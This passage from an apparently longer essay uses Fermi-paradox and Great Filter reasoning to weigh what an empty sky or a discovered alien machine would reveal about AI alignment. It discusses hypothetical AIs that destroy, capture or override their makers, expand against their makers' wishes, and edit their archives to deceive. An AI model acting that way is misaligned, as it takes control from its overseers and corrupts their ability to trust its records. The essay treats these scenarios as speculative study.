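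If we start instead with only a 10% chance of 1,000 civilizations, the probability that AIs usually expand falls from 0.5 to just 0.48. Somebody who already thought that intelligent life was rare learns almost nothing about AI from an empty sky. Lewis acknowledged that a planet might have one chance in a googol (10¹⁰⁰) of producing intelligent life, and that such life might still have only one chance in ten of surviving the arrival of AI. He nevertheless thought the empty sky was substantial evidence for lowering AI's share of the total risk, which is right only for people who initially expected other civilizations.

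### Machines that stay home, and machines that die

The easiest way to make e small is to suppose that the AIs have modest goals. In a comment on *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, the version of Lewis's essay on the forum LessWrong, one reader suggested an AI that only stimulates its own reward signal and has no use for a second solar system. Another reader, replying to Armstrong, argued that such AIs might be typical because most disastrous AIs would be either failed attempts at a safe one or weapons. Engineers who care about safety would limit the system's goals to their own planet to make it easier to reason about and to limit the damage. Weapons designers would do the same for efficiency. These limits might hold even if everything else about the design went wrong.

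The usual answer is instrumental convergence, since most of the energy an AI could use lies outside its home system. The same reader objected that an AI that thinks fast and cares only about events on one planet gains nothing from energy that will take thousands of years to arrive. That seems correct about energy, but it leaves out protection. An AI with purely local goals could still want to know about rivals around other stars, or to stop them before they reach it.

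One unambitious AI is plausible, but a sky that looks empty despite holding 1,000 civilizations requires about 997 of them, and one engineer's mistake in setting the limits would break the pattern. The explanation works better if a common cause keeps all AIs at home, because they would then share one very small e. Martin Rees and Mario Livio propose such a cause, and *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox* quotes them in order to disagree. They say that natural selection favored survival of the fittest, whereas the evolution of machines will not involve natural selection and so "need not be aggressive or expansionist at all". But "need not" is too weak, because silence requires that machines almost never expand. Hanson's point about reproduction also counts against their proposal, because if even a few machine lines copy themselves, those lines will dominate the future.

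War avoids the difficulty about motives because it leaves no machine behind. One commenter on Armstrong's post suggested that species usually perish on the verge of developing AI, but didn't name a cause. Another found this unlikely, because civilizations would explore technologies in different orders. A destructive technology could stop nearly all of them only if it came directly before superintelligence, and the commenter wondered whether AI-powered weapons might fit. They fit better than most candidates, since it is hard to develop superintelligence without first having AI good enough to fight with. Even so, nearly every war would have to kill everybody, because survivors could rebuild and try again. The wars would also be little evidence of misalignment, since weapons that destroy a civilization may be doing exactly what each side told them to do.

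The machines might instead outlive their makers for a while and then fail. Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009), in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, argue that exponential growth can't last, so a civilization that expands quickly may collapse on the scale of a planet, a solar system or even the galaxy. They had civilizations like ours in mind, but a machine that uses up its surroundings faces the same limits. A collapse on one planet would fit the empty sky. A collapse after the machines had spread fits less well because, as Garrett says of biological settlers, a population on several worlds no longer has a single point of failure. Whatever killed the machines at one star would have to happen at all the others too.

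Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, proposes falling birth rates as a much gentler filter. If the worldwide average settles at about 1.35 children per woman, his model has the human population peaking in 2084 and dropping to around 10,000 by the year 3000. He expects other intelligent species to decline the same way. Machines would take over more and more of the work, but Dougan thinks they would remain tools and stop once nobody was left to use them. He infers from the empty sky that machines do not become conscious, since otherwise we would see them colonizing the universe.

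That inference relies too heavily on consciousness. A probe that mines an asteroid and copies itself needs a working program and spare parts, and Hanson's account of colonization doesn't depend on whether the probe feels anything. A civilization could die out peacefully and leave such probes running. Dougan must also assume that no declining species ever launches a machine that can operate unattended, but a shrinking population that relies on machines would have good reasons to build one.

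### Expansion too fast to see

Perhaps AIs do expand, but so fast that we would get little warning. A wave of machines travelling at speed v from a distance d arrives d/v − d/c after the first light from its departure, where c is the speed of light. A wave from the far side of the galaxy, 100,000 light years away, would be visible for 900,000 years before it arrived if it moved at a tenth of the speed of light, but for only 100 years if it moved at 99.9% of the speed of light. At the higher speed, the machines would already have reached all but 0.3% of the space that light from their expansion had reached.

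A reader of Lewis's essay argued on this basis that we should expect silence. Beings who can wonder about aliens live only in places the machines have not reached, and if the machines travel almost as fast as light, almost everyone in those places is also too far away to have seen them. Even if every civilization produced expanding AIs, friendly or hostile, a young civilization would still see an empty sky.

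The main engineering doubt is that nobody knows how to stop a probe moving at that speed without destroying it. Another reader's more serious objection was that if life were common and expanded this fast, the machines would have taken most of the available planets early in the history of the universe. Nearly all the young civilizations with empty skies would then have lived in that early period, but Earth came late, and many planets around it are billions of years older. The first reader conceded that this was worrying. Great speed explains why we don't see a wave approaching, but not why none arrived long ago.

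The strength of the objection depends on the dispute about survival described earlier. If Earth's survival is itself evidence, as Thomas holds, then every year without an invasion counts against fast expansion. Anyone who instead conditions on being somewhere that survived can't use survival this way, but can still ask why we appeared so late.

### Popov and Ivliev on what a rational machine would do

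Two works from 2026 assume that AI neither fails nor rebels. The astrophysicist Sergey Popov published one of them in May in the Russian science newspaper *Troitsky Variant*. He argues that civilizations become too complex for their biological members to steer and hand more and more big decisions to AI, which then sees no good reason to fill a galaxy. In Universe Today's summary, a truly rational AI would reject human motives for space travel, such as romance. If romance and prestige were the main reasons to expand into space, expansion would stop once the AI took charge.

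This account doesn't require any civilization to die out. Every civilization in the galaxy could have solved its alignment problem and then followed its AI's sensible advice to stay at home. Popov has to assume that civilizations everywhere delegate such decisions to AI, that the case for large-scale expansion rests on irrational motives, and that hardly any AI finds a better case. The last assumption is hard to reconcile with orthogonality. Being rational helps an agent reach its goals, and if one of those goals needs a great deal of matter, a more rational agent will be better at collecting it. Popov therefore needs something close to value convergence, or an argument that expansion is a poor way to achieve almost every goal.

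In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, Ivliev (2026) accepts Popov's point about prestige but rejects his conclusion. The threshold that matters to Ivliev is "autonomous AI-cosmoindustry", the stage at which AI can run, repair and extend industry away from the home planet with little biological help. He guesses that humanity is 50 to 200 years from it. Any civilization beyond that stage has the resources to send copies of its knowledge, and perhaps of its genomes, to other stars as insurance against disaster at home.

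The cost is small. A 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light carries about 4.5 × 10¹³ joules of kinetic energy. A square kilometre of solar collectors at Earth's distance from the Sun would gather that in roughly nine hours. There are some 10,000 target systems within 100 light years, so a programme lasting 10,000 years would need to launch one probe a year. If each successful probe built two or three more from local materials, there would be between a million and a billion of them within a few million years. Ivliev writes the condition for starting such a programme as

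pV > c

where p is the chance per billion years of a catastrophe that would wipe out a civilization in one place, V is the value it sets on its survival and heritage, and c is the cost of the programme. Since c is tiny, almost any p and V will do. The inequality does take for granted that the copies would save what the civilization values. A civilization that cares about its living members, and regards an archive around another star as no substitute for them, could face a large p and still not bother.

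Ivliev expects the expansion to be quiet, with small probes that lie dormant for long periods, use little power and strictly control their copying. Astronomers would then see no enclosed stars or heated galaxies. He cites the G-HAT survey, which searched infrared data for galaxies where technology had turned much of the starlight into waste heat and found no obvious case. That result is evidence against conspicuous expansion on the scale of a galaxy, but it does not rule out small probes in the asteroid belt.

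He thinks, though, that the sky is silent because there was nobody to send the probes. If even one old civilization within reach had passed the threshold, he says, we should expect to find its artefacts in or near the solar system. Their absence therefore suggests that the filter comes before autonomous industry in space, and he lists AI alignment among the things that may make that stage so hard to reach. Garrett places the filter at the birth of superintelligence, but this account places it later and allows for an AI that kills its makers before it can survive without them.

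The two halves of Ivliev's proposal are in tension, because the quieter the probes are, the less it means that we haven't found one. He grants that searches for artefacts remain underdeveloped. If 1,000 civilizations had all sent probes here, and we had one chance in 10,000 of noticing each civilization's probes by now, we would still see nothing 90% of the time. His reply to Popov raises another difficulty. He argues there that civilizations differ, and that a small minority of expanders would be enough to fill the region. By the same reasoning, a small minority of *loud* expanders would be enough for us to see. Quietness can therefore explain the silence only if nearly all of them are quiet, and Ivliev himself distrusts explanations that need nearly every civilization to behave alike. In his account, the rarity of civilizations that get far enough to send probes explains the silence.

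### A common catastrophe need not be the Great Filter

None of this measures how often AI turns against its makers. Let m be the share of advanced AIs that do so. Write x for the chance that one of these goes on to expand visibly, and y for the chance that an aligned one does. Then:

e = m × x + (1 − m) × y

Silence limits e, but if aligned and misaligned machines are equally likely to expand, x equals y and m drops out of the equation. If x and y are both 0.001 and there are 1,000 civilizations, the chance of silence is 37% whether AI destroys 99% of its makers or 1% of them.

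Silence is evidence about m only if aligned and misaligned machines behave differently. If x is 0.003 and y is 0.0003, silence is about fourteen times as likely when 1% of AIs are misaligned as when 99% are. Swapping the two values reverses the ratio. There are arguments that either value could be larger. Misaligned AIs may have goals that use up matter without limit, while aligned ones hold back for the sort of reasons Popov gives. Or misaligned AIs may be failed designs with narrow aims, while aligned ones carry out their makers' wish to explore space. Nobody has data that would settle which case is more common, and a discovered machine would provide the first.

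People who feared AI have generally not based their case on the empty sky. A commenter on Lewis's essay recalled that researchers around the Singularity Institute, then the main organization working on the danger, had always thought hostile AI made the puzzle of the Great Filter worse. They considered AI dangerous because goals are hard to specify.

A catastrophe can also be common but a trivial part of the filter. Suppose AI destroys nine out of ten civilizations that build it and leaves no machine that spreads. One in ten survives, so AI accounts for one factor of ten in a filter of 10²¹, or about 5% of it on a logarithmic scale. The other twenty factors of ten could lie in the origin of cells or of brains. With so few civilizations, the sky would be just as empty if AI destroyed only one in ten of them.

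## What a single alien machine would say about where the filter lies

An empty sky suggests some step between dead matter and visible expansion is extremely hard, but it doesn't show which one. Finding life elsewhere would help locate that step. Hanson expected most such discoveries to be bad news for humanity. A machine that has crossed interstellar space would be a partial exception.

### Why finding life is usually bad news

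From the silence, we can estimate roughly how small the product of all the steps' probabilities must be. If a discovery makes one step look easier, the others must be harder for the product to stay that small. Hanson's illustrative chain had eleven steps with a one-in-a-hundred chance each, the last being survival of the near future. Suppose we find microbes on Mars that arose independently of life on Earth, making one biological step practically certain. If the other ten steps are equally difficult, each has about a 1-in-158 chance, and humanity's chance of surviving the near future falls from 1% to about 0.6%.

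The loss is small because we have already passed nine of those ten steps. If civilizations at our stage were common, all the past steps would be easy, and the last step alone would have to account for the whole factor of 10²². Hanson therefore thought that radio signals from another civilization would be bad news, and worse the nearer their source.

Bostrom popularized the argument in his 2008 essay *Where Are They?*, in which he hoped that Mars would prove sterile: "Dead rocks and lifeless sands would lift my spirit" (quoted in Haqq-Misra et al.).

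The rule applies most strongly to people who currently think the filter is early. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) argues against the model of improbable biological steps that people usually cite as grounds for hope for an early filter. If its criticism is right, the outlook was already worse than Hanson thought, and microbes on Mars would change it less.

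### What a machine adds

A machine from another star comes from a lineage that has passed every early step and at least part of the late stage. Finding one suggests that the early steps are easier than we thought, which is bad news because it makes the filter more likely to lie ahead of us. It also proves that something can get from our stage to interstellar flight. That is encouraging, though the survivor may be an AI that outlived its makers.

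To see which effect is larger, we can adapt a model from Verendel and Häggström (2016), in *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity*. They write N for the number of planets in the observable universe that could support life, p for the chance that such a planet produces a civilization at our stage, and q for the chance that this civilization goes on to become visible across the universe. Silence means that N × p × q is not very large. For a machine we need to split q into two parts:

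q = s × t

Here s is the chance that a civilization at our stage produces a line of machines that reaches other stars, and t is the chance that such a line then expands visibly.

As long as finds are rare, the chance of making one is roughly proportional to how many such things exist. The number of civilizations at our stage is proportional to p, and the number of interstellar machine lines to p × s. The likelihood ratios for a late filter against an early one are therefore:

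- for a civilization like ours: p(late) / p(early)
- for an interstellar machine: [p(late) / p(early)] × [s(late) / s(early)]

The second factor in the machine's ratio is the good news, and the table illustrates its effect with invented values. Three of the four hypotheses start out equally likely. The fourth, that every step up to interstellar flight is fairly easy, starts at only 0.1% because it fits the empty sky badly.

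| Steps behind us / steps up to interstellar flight | p | s | Before any find | After finding a civilization like ours | After finding an interstellar machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard / easy | 10⁻⁶ | 0.1 | 33.3% | 0.1% | 20% |
| Easy / hard | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁴ | 33.3% | 99.5% | 20% |
| Hard / hard | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁴ | 33.3% | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| Easy / easy | 10⁻³ | 0.1 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 60% |
| **Average value of s** | | | **3.3%** | **0.05%** | **8.0%** |

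In this example, finding a civilization like ours cuts our own chance of giving rise to an interstellar line from 3.3% to 0.05%, while finding the machine raises it to 8%. The machine doesn't help us decide between an early filter and a late one, the first two rows, because p × s is 10⁻⁷ in both and a machine is therefore equally likely under either. Our chance improves because of the other two rows. The machine nearly rules out the possibility that everything is hard, and makes it more likely that everything up to interstellar flight is fairly easy.

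With other numbers, finding a machine could be bad news. If p in the second row were 0.1 instead of 10⁻³, that row would predict a hundred times as many machines as the first. Its probability would then be about 96%, and the average s would fall to about 0.4%.

### The difficulty moves past the launch

If the steps up to interstellar flight are easier than we thought, then t, the chance that a machine line goes on to expand visibly, must be low enough to explain the silence. Hanson warned that an event happening only once per galaxy would still leave most of the filter unexplained, because nothing has arrived from other galaxies either. His figure of 10²¹ stars is equivalent to about ten billion galaxies the size of ours. If each produced one interstellar machine line and we see none expanding, t is probably below about 3 in 10 billion.

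That estimate is crude, because we see distant galaxies as they were long ago and ours may be unusual. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, reached a less extreme figure with a fuller model. They call civilizations "loud" if they expand and visibly change the space they occupy, and "quiet" if they are hard to see. In the model, loud civilizations already control 40–50% of the universe and expand so fast that we don't see them coming. Assuming that loud civilizations develop from quiet ones, fewer than about 1 in 10,000 quiet civilizations can become loud if we are to expect even one other quiet civilization in our galaxy's whole history. A machine from a quiet civilization in the Milky Way would be evidence that the proportion is that low. The model assumes hard biological steps, so the criticism of those steps applies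 to it too.

A machine from another galaxy would not require advanced civilizations to be as common as one from our own galaxy would. Vinding considers a case with an average of one advanced civilization per sphere with a radius of 300 million light years, which would contain about 67,500 large galaxies. Visitors from that far away could have reached us by now. The light from more distant spheres is so old that we might see no civilizations there even if one in three were conspicuous.

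A low t need not mean disaster. Ivliev would expect it because he thinks advanced machines normally expand quietly. But t would be just as low if machine lines regularly broke down after a few stops, or if something destroyed them. Finding one machine would show that the difficulty comes after launch, but not which of these explains the low t.

### How the prior decides

Verendel and Häggström used three priors to test Hanson's and Bostrom's rule that finding extraterrestrial life is bad news. In the first two, p and q are independent. The first prior makes every value of each equally likely, and the second makes every order of magnitude equally likely. Both support the rule. In the third, p and q are perfectly correlated, and the rule fails. Only the third and fourth rows of the table then remain, so anything that makes the past look easier makes the future look easier too.

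*Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity* considers the third prior a bit too extreme, but this prior shows that the rule depends on an assumption about how past and future difficulties are related. The paper also concludes that any result is highly tentative because, unlike in most sciences, there is neither independent evidence to support the prior nor enough data to outweigh it.

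Peacock (2018), in *Fermi and Lotka*, gives a reason to think that past and future difficulties are related. He doubts that any single danger could destroy nearly every species at the same stage, and proposes that the filter is the accumulated toll of asteroids, eruptions, epidemics, wars and other dangers. We would then still face the same kinds of danger that we have survived so far, and finding complex alien life would be good news because it would mean that the universe is less deadly than we feared.

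Peacock models survival on Lotka's law, which A. J. Lotka proposed in 1926 after finding that the share of scientific authors with n papers falls off roughly as 0.6/n². If survival followed the same curve, about one species in 17,000 would get through 100 threats. For the odds to fall to one in 10²¹, a species would have to face about 24 billion threats, so a curve this gentle can't account for most of Hanson's filter. Peacock does not claim to know the right exponent, and a steeper curve would account for more of the filter. His point about probes holds whatever the exponent, because they also face long series of hazards, and a machine that arrives in working order has survived many of them.

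The assumptions about observers described earlier also matter. Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, combine the self-indication assumption with a model of civilizations that spread from galaxy to galaxy at a constant speed. Self-indication makes them pessimistic before any survey, because it divides the prior probability of each value of q by q. Someone who thought 0.1 and 0.001 were equally likely would now give 99% to the lower value. A sky survey would then leave their estimate of q unchanged, whether it found no expanding civilizations, one or several.

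This happens because the expected number of expanding civilizations depends on q multiplied by γ, the rate at which civilizations like ours appear. Olson and Ord spread their prior for γ evenly over many orders of magnitude, so a sighting could mean either that civilizations like ours are rare and often succeed or that they are common and seldom do. The table above gave a more optimistic result partly because p could not rise above 10⁻³. In Olson and Ord's model, the estimate of q returns to its original value only when humanity successfully starts its own cosmic expansion, which is too late for the information to help us.

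### What a survey could measure

A single machine provides one success and no count of failures. Haqq-Misra and colleagues worked out what astronomers could learn from a survey of planets, where they would know both. Let η be the share of planets with some feature, such as signs of life. The chance that n planets all lack it is (1 − η)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 1 − c, where c is the confidence we want, gives the number of planets to examine:

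n = log(1 − c) / log(1 − η)

LUVOIR, a space telescope that NASA was studying at the time, might have examined about 60 rocky planets at suitable distances from their stars. If it found no life on any of them, astronomers could be 95% confident that at most 5% of such planets are inhabited. For technology the formula becomes

n = log(1 − c) / [η(life) × log(1 − η(tech))]

because only inhabited planets can develop it. Here η(tech) is the share of *inhabited* planets with visible technology. If 5% of the 60 planets are inhabited, a search that finds no technology limits η(tech) to 64%. Such a weak limit is no surprise, as the sample would contain only about three living worlds. If the true share of inhabited planets were 1%, the limit would be about 99%, and the search would tell us practically nothing about technology. If every planet had life, on the other hand, the same search would limit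 η(tech) to 5%.

Haqq-Misra and his co-authors would celebrate if they found many planets with lasting, planet-wide technology, because numerous civilizations would have got through the stage of rapidly growing energy use that humanity is in now. They would worry if they found that life is common but technology is absent. They estimate that it would take roughly 50 planets to establish the first result, 100 to establish the second and 3,000 to show that both life and technology are rare.

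If life is rare but most inhabited planets have technology, life may tend to develop technology wherever it begins, which would reassure us. Or life from one planet may have settled all the others, in which case a hundred technological worlds are evidence of only one success. Similarly, a million probes descended from one launch are evidence of only one civilization, or its AI, reaching the stars.

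### Four possible finds

| Find | Early steps | Late steps |
|---|---|---|
| A dead probe near Earth | Easier than we thought | Little change if the probe is simple; if it could copy itself, something got well past our stage |
| A working probe near Earth | Easier than we thought | At least one line has survived since its launch |
| Several unrelated probes | Not very hard, at least in this region | Reaching other stars is repeatable, but visible expansion afterwards looks very rare |
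| A visibly engineered galaxy | Hardly any change | Visible expansion is possible, though extremely rare |

A dead probe could be the worst of these finds. Humanity has already launched the Voyager spacecraft out of the solar system and still faces every late danger. A similar alien probe would show only that its makers had reached our stage, so the rule about civilizations like ours would apply in full. A wreck with equipment for braking, mining and copying itself would be more encouraging, because humans can't yet build one. Ivliev mentions a proposal by Davies and Wagner to look for alien artefacts in detailed images of the Moon, where the remains of either kind might turn up.

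A working probe is also evidence that a machine can survive after launch. The strength of this evidence depends on how long the probe has been running and whether it repairs itself or has merely drifted in the cold.

Several probes from independent lineages would be much better evidence than several copies of one design. A single successful lineage near us might be a fluke, but five unrelated ones would make it hard to believe that either the early steps or interstellar flight is extremely difficult around here. They would also make the silence harder to explain, since all five could have expanded visibly and none did. The five alone would be weak evidence of how unlikely such expansion is, because even if each had a 45% chance of it, there would be about a one in twenty chance that none expanded.

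Finding an engineered galaxy would barely change our estimate of the filter's size, because we would go from knowing of no successes among 10²¹ stars to knowing of one. It would prove that a civilization or its machines can pass every step, and rule out the comforting idea that physics forbids expansion. Other explanations, including extinction, would then become more likely for the galaxies that still look natural. If Kipping is right that first detections favour unusually loud civilizations, the engineered galaxy's history may not be typical.

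### If the makers are our distant relatives

All of this assumes that the makers' life began separately from ours. *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth* (2011) found that life's quick start here is compatible with an arbitrarily low chance of life arising on a given planet, and that one independent origin would be much stronger evidence that the chance is not extremely low. *Quantifying the information impact of future searches for exoplanetary biosignatures* (2020) found that a single detection of life nearby would considerably change even a pessimist's estimate of how common life is, but that the result changes if life on neighbouring planets is correlated.

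One cause of correlation is panspermia, the spread of life between planets or stars. Hanson noted that if life had started on either Mars or Earth and spread to the other, finding it on both would teach us little. Vinding extends the idea to "panspermia siblings", civilizations elsewhere in the galaxy whose life came from the same source as ours. He adds a weaker version in which space supplied only the organic molecules, perhaps in a mixture found only in the Milky Way. In either case, we could have neighbours in a universe that is otherwise almost lifeless.

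The machine would be better news for humanity's prospects if its makers shared our origin. Suppose the hard early step in the table was the origin of life, and the makers and we both descend from the one time it happened. The first row would then no longer imply fewer machines than the last, because the makers did not have to repeat the hard step. Finding the machine would raise the average value of s to nearly 10%, rather than 8%. The filter could still be early, and we would know that relatives who had the same lucky start had reached other stars. However, a metal and silicon machine might carry no trace of its makers' chemistry, so we might not be able to tell whether we were related to them.

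### Visitors who are themselves the filter

The machine could also be what stops civilizations like ours. Suppose that 1,000 civilizations in some region reach our stage, each able to expand if left alone, and that the first to expand prevents the rest from following. The machine's makers expand, but the other 999 civilizations fail, which amounts to a severe late filter. Humans who found the machine would know that they were not the first, and their chance of expanding would be zero for as long as the machine was willing and able to stop them.

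Hanson described one way this might happen. The first civilization able to expand might care intensely about keeping the universe in its natural state, and impose that preference on everyone who came later. He thought it would need to travel faster than light to do this alone. Otherwise, nearly all expanding civilizations would have to share the preference and devote a lot of resources to keeping out intruders. Our galaxy also looks much like its neighbours, so a nature reserve covering only the Milky Way would not explain the wider silence. An enforcer within a few hundred light years is easier to imagine, and it could end humanity's prospects of expansion without being the reason the rest of the sky is empty.

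Hanson and colleagues model a harsher imposed filter, in which loud civilizations prevent anyone like us from appearing in the space they control. *"First in, last out" solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2018) argues that our planet is intact because we are the first to arrive, and that we will most likely be the last to leave. It attributes this to social forces that no amount of moral progress can restrain. A capable alien machine near an inhabited Earth would count against both accounts, at least as descriptions of every civilization that spreads.

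A machine that intends to prevent rivals has no reason to act until one becomes dangerous, so its restraint so far is about as likely whether or not it would eventually stop us. In the earlier example, finding the machine raised our chance of giving rise to an interstellar line from 3.3% to 8%. If b is the probability that the machine would stop us, the 8% becomes 8% × (1 − b), and the find lowers our chance overall once b exceeds about 58%.

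Several unrelated machines near Earth would be some evidence that b is low, because the first to arrive evidently did not, or could not, keep out the others. Knowing what had happened to other young civilizations would be more useful. If the visitors had been here for a hundred million years and every civilization nearby had stopped at about our level, that would matter more than their good behaviour towards us. Even then, humanity might survive for a very long time, since the visitors could prevent civilizations from expanding without wiping them out.

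## What became of the makers, and whether the machine's account can be trusted

Learning what happened to the machine's makers would bear on alignment more directly than anything else we could find out, because restraint towards Earth shows only how the machine treats strangers. We couldn't infer the makers' fate from the machine's calm behaviour, since they might be directing it from home, or it might have killed them a million years ago and have no use for Earth.

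De Visscher (2020), in *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos*, describes how an AI could be calm towards other species without being aligned with its makers. Biological beings send out a self-replicating AI to find habitable planets and make them fit to live on, so that their species has the best chance of surviving. De Visscher expects the AI to gain other objectives, planned or not, such as preserving itself and becoming more intelligent. If it came across an unrelated biological species, it would probably regard the species as neither a threat nor a resource, and would ignore or study it. It would be just as calm whether it still served its makers or its newer objectives had replaced the original one.

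### Five fates

The makers may be alive and able to change the machine's goals or switch it off. This would be the clearest success, although "the makers" could be one ruling family whose machine helped it defeat everybody else.

The makers may be alive but dependent on the machine, which feeds and protects them and makes every important decision. They couldn't overrule it if they tried. Whether that is a failure depends on what they want. They are prisoners if they would leave given the chance, but if they chose this arrangement and would choose it again, the AI is aligned and they have given up control of it.

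A machine might also keep its makers alive only for the sake of its reputation. *Warning aliens about the dangerous AI we might create*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes that humanity broadcast a rule to alien civilizations that they should treat an AI better if it treated its creators well. A misaligned AI that expected to meet other civilizations would then have a reason to let humans live decently. This might be good for us, but if such rules were common, living makers would be weaker evidence that a machine was aligned.

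The makers may have merged with the machine. *Observational Signatures of Self-Destructive Civilisations* (Stevens, Forgan and O'Malley James, 2015) considers civilizations that have "surpassed (or succumbed to)" a technological singularity, meaning runaway technological change, and treats this as a transformation more than a death. For alignment, the difference between surpassing and succumbing matters most. Alignment succeeded if the makers merged willingly and what they cared about still guides the result, but if the machine scanned them by force and kept the parts it found useful, it destroyed them.

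The machine may have destroyed them outright. That usually means it was misaligned, with the exception of weapons that did what one side ordered.

Finally, the makers may have died of something else, such as an asteroid, a war fought without AI, or the slow decline in births that Dougan predicts. The machine could have been loyal to the end and might still be carrying out its last instructions. If the machine is very old, we should expect its makers to be gone. In the base case of a simulation, De Visscher gives biological technological civilizations a median lifetime of 1,000 years and artificial intelligences a median of a million. With those lifetimes, the makers would be gone for 99.9% of the machine's existence even if it never hurt anyone. If we arrived at a random moment, we would be almost as likely to find them missing as if the machine had killed them early on, so their absence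 is practically no evidence of a killing.

### Traces that could separate them

| Fate of the makers | Chain of command | Service to the makers' needs | Home system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alive and in charge | Their orders arrive and override the machine's plans | Continues | Signs of current activity |
| Alive but kept | The machine ignores orders it disagrees with | Continues | Much the same |
| Merged | Nobody separate gives the orders | Power and computing replace food and air | Industry, perhaps with little biology |
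| Destroyed by the machine | Orders stop, and the machine's conduct changes at about the same time | Stops | Ruins, or the machine's own industry |
| Dead of other causes | Orders stop, and the machine keeps following the last ones | May continue with nobody to benefit | Ruins, or nothing visible |

The home system is the only one of these that astronomers could examine without the machine's cooperation, provided they knew which star it was. Using Earth as a test case, Stevens and colleagues asked what traces a civilization would leave if it destroyed itself, and how long they would last. Most are faint or brief. For us to detect the flash of a nuclear war outside the solar system, the war would have to release at least a billion times the energy of Earth's arsenals. Fallout would make the planet's upper atmosphere glow for several years, and dust would darken the atmosphere for ten years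 or more, though an asteroid impact can also raise dust. If an engineered virus killed every animal, the decaying bodies would give off gases for about 30 years. If tiny self-replicating machines turned the living world into dust, rivers and seas might take several thousand years to bury the dust.

Longer-lasting traces reveal less about who is still alive. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), a family of industrial gases, can remain detectable for 10 to 100,000 years, depending on the type. Finding short-lived CFCs in an atmosphere would mean that factories were still producing them. If only long-lived ones remained, the makers would have died, stopped using CFCs, or gone through a singularity. Nuclear waste dumped into a star would in some cases be detectable in the star's light for a long time, but it would show only that somebody intelligent had been there. None of these traces is specific to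 AI. If a superintelligence used an engineered virus to eliminate its makers, as Garrett fears, the planet would look the same as one where a biological war had taken place.

Telescopes can show later events at the machine's home star than any it could have witnessed there, though it may have received news on the way. Suppose it came from a star 100 light years away at 1% of the speed of light. The journey took 10,000 years, and the light reaching us today left that star at least 9,900 years after the launch. But light from before the launch passed Earth long ago. If the machine killed its makers and then set out, we would now see the star as it was at least 9,900 years after the killing. The glow, the decay gases and most likely the dust would be gone.

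For earlier history, people would need archives. A machine that holds its makers' orders, design notes and records of their disputes could answer most of the questions in the table, but it has had thousands of years to edit those files. Records from a probe of the same line would be more useful if that probe had stopped working before the surviving machine had any reason to lie. If two archives separated early and still agree, the agreement would be hard to explain by later editing, although both could contain a lie recorded before the machines left home.

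Continued service to the makers takes more resources to fake. *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (Hein and Baxter, 2018) describes a "Founder" probe that would build a habitat from local materials, raise a first generation of colonists from embryos or stored genetic data, and teach them how to live there. Suppose the alien machine carries its makers' genomes and has spent a large share of its energy for thousands of years on keeping them intact. Very few goals would lead a machine to destroy its makers and then spend that much energy preserving their genomes. But service alone wouldn't show whether living makers are in charge or captive, since captives also need air and food. To find out, we would have to see what happens when the makers and the machine disagree.

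### What one success is worth

Suppose the traces are good enough to settle the matter, and the makers kept control of their AI. Let q be the share of AI-building civilizations that manage this. Someone with no idea what q is might start with a uniform prior, which makes every value from 0 to 1 equally likely and has a mean of 0.5. If the machine comes from a civilization picked at random, the probability of finding a success is q itself. Multiplying the prior by q and rescaling gives a new density for q:

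p(q | one success) = 2q

The mean of this curve is 2/3. The probability that q lies below any value x is x², so the 5th percentile is the square root of 0.05, about 0.22. One confirmed success would therefore make optimism reasonable but leave a 5% chance that more than about 78% of civilizations lose control.

The machine is unlikely to be a random pick. Besides the bias towards long-lived machines, an AI that destroyed its makers might have had no interest in leaving home, or might have broken down without anyone to repair it. Let r be the chance of meeting a machine from a failed civilization, divided by the chance of meeting one from a successful civilization. The probability that the machine we meet comes from a success is then

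q / (q + r(1 − q))

| Chance of meeting a failure's machine, relative to a success's (r) | Mean of q after one success | 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.12 |
| 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.07 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

If machines from failures are ten times less likely to reach us, meeting one success raises our mean estimate of the success rate only from 0.50 to 0.56. If they never reach us, any machine we meet must come from a success, so we learn nothing about the rate from meeting one. The bias could also go the other way. Controlled machines might stay at home because their makers asked them to, while uncontrolled ones spread. A success would then be less expected, and so stronger evidence that successes are common.

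The harder it is to meet machines that have escaped their makers' control, the more we would learn from a confirmed failure and the less from a confirmed success. With r at 0.1, meeting an escaped machine would lower the mean of q to 0.21, compared with 0.33 if both kinds were equally easy to meet. The drop is larger because finding a machine that is so hard to meet suggests that there are a great many of them.

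These figures assume that we met some machine. Someone who knew roughly how many civilizations had built AI could also count the meeting itself as evidence. When r is 0.1, a higher q means more machines within reach, and including this brings the mean after one success back to 0.67. But if someone's estimate of the number of civilizations is uncertain by many orders of magnitude, a larger number of civilizations could explain the meeting just as well, so their mean should stay close to 0.56.

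All this assumes that we know the makers' fate. If we know only that the machine is calm, the result depends on how much more likely a machine from a success is to be calm than one from a failure. If it is twice as likely, and both kinds are equally easy to meet, the mean of q rises from 0.50 to 0.56. If De Visscher is right that an AI with its own objectives would ignore us anyway, both kinds are about equally likely to be calm, and the mean stays at 0.50.

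### A probe that waits for orders

The machine's design might reveal something about alignment that its behaviour doesn't. For example, a probe might watch Earth, send reports home and do nothing else until it receives instructions. Its senders could cross interstellar space, so they could presumably build a capable AI. They may have made the probe wait because they never found a way to trust an AI that acts on its own, which would suggest that alignment is very hard.

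Human space agencies already fly probes that behave like this. Hein and Baxter note that Mars rovers stop or back away when they meet an unexpected obstacle, and that today's probes generally wait for orders from Earth when something new happens. The engineers who build them have more ordinary worries, such as losing an expensive vehicle to rough terrain.

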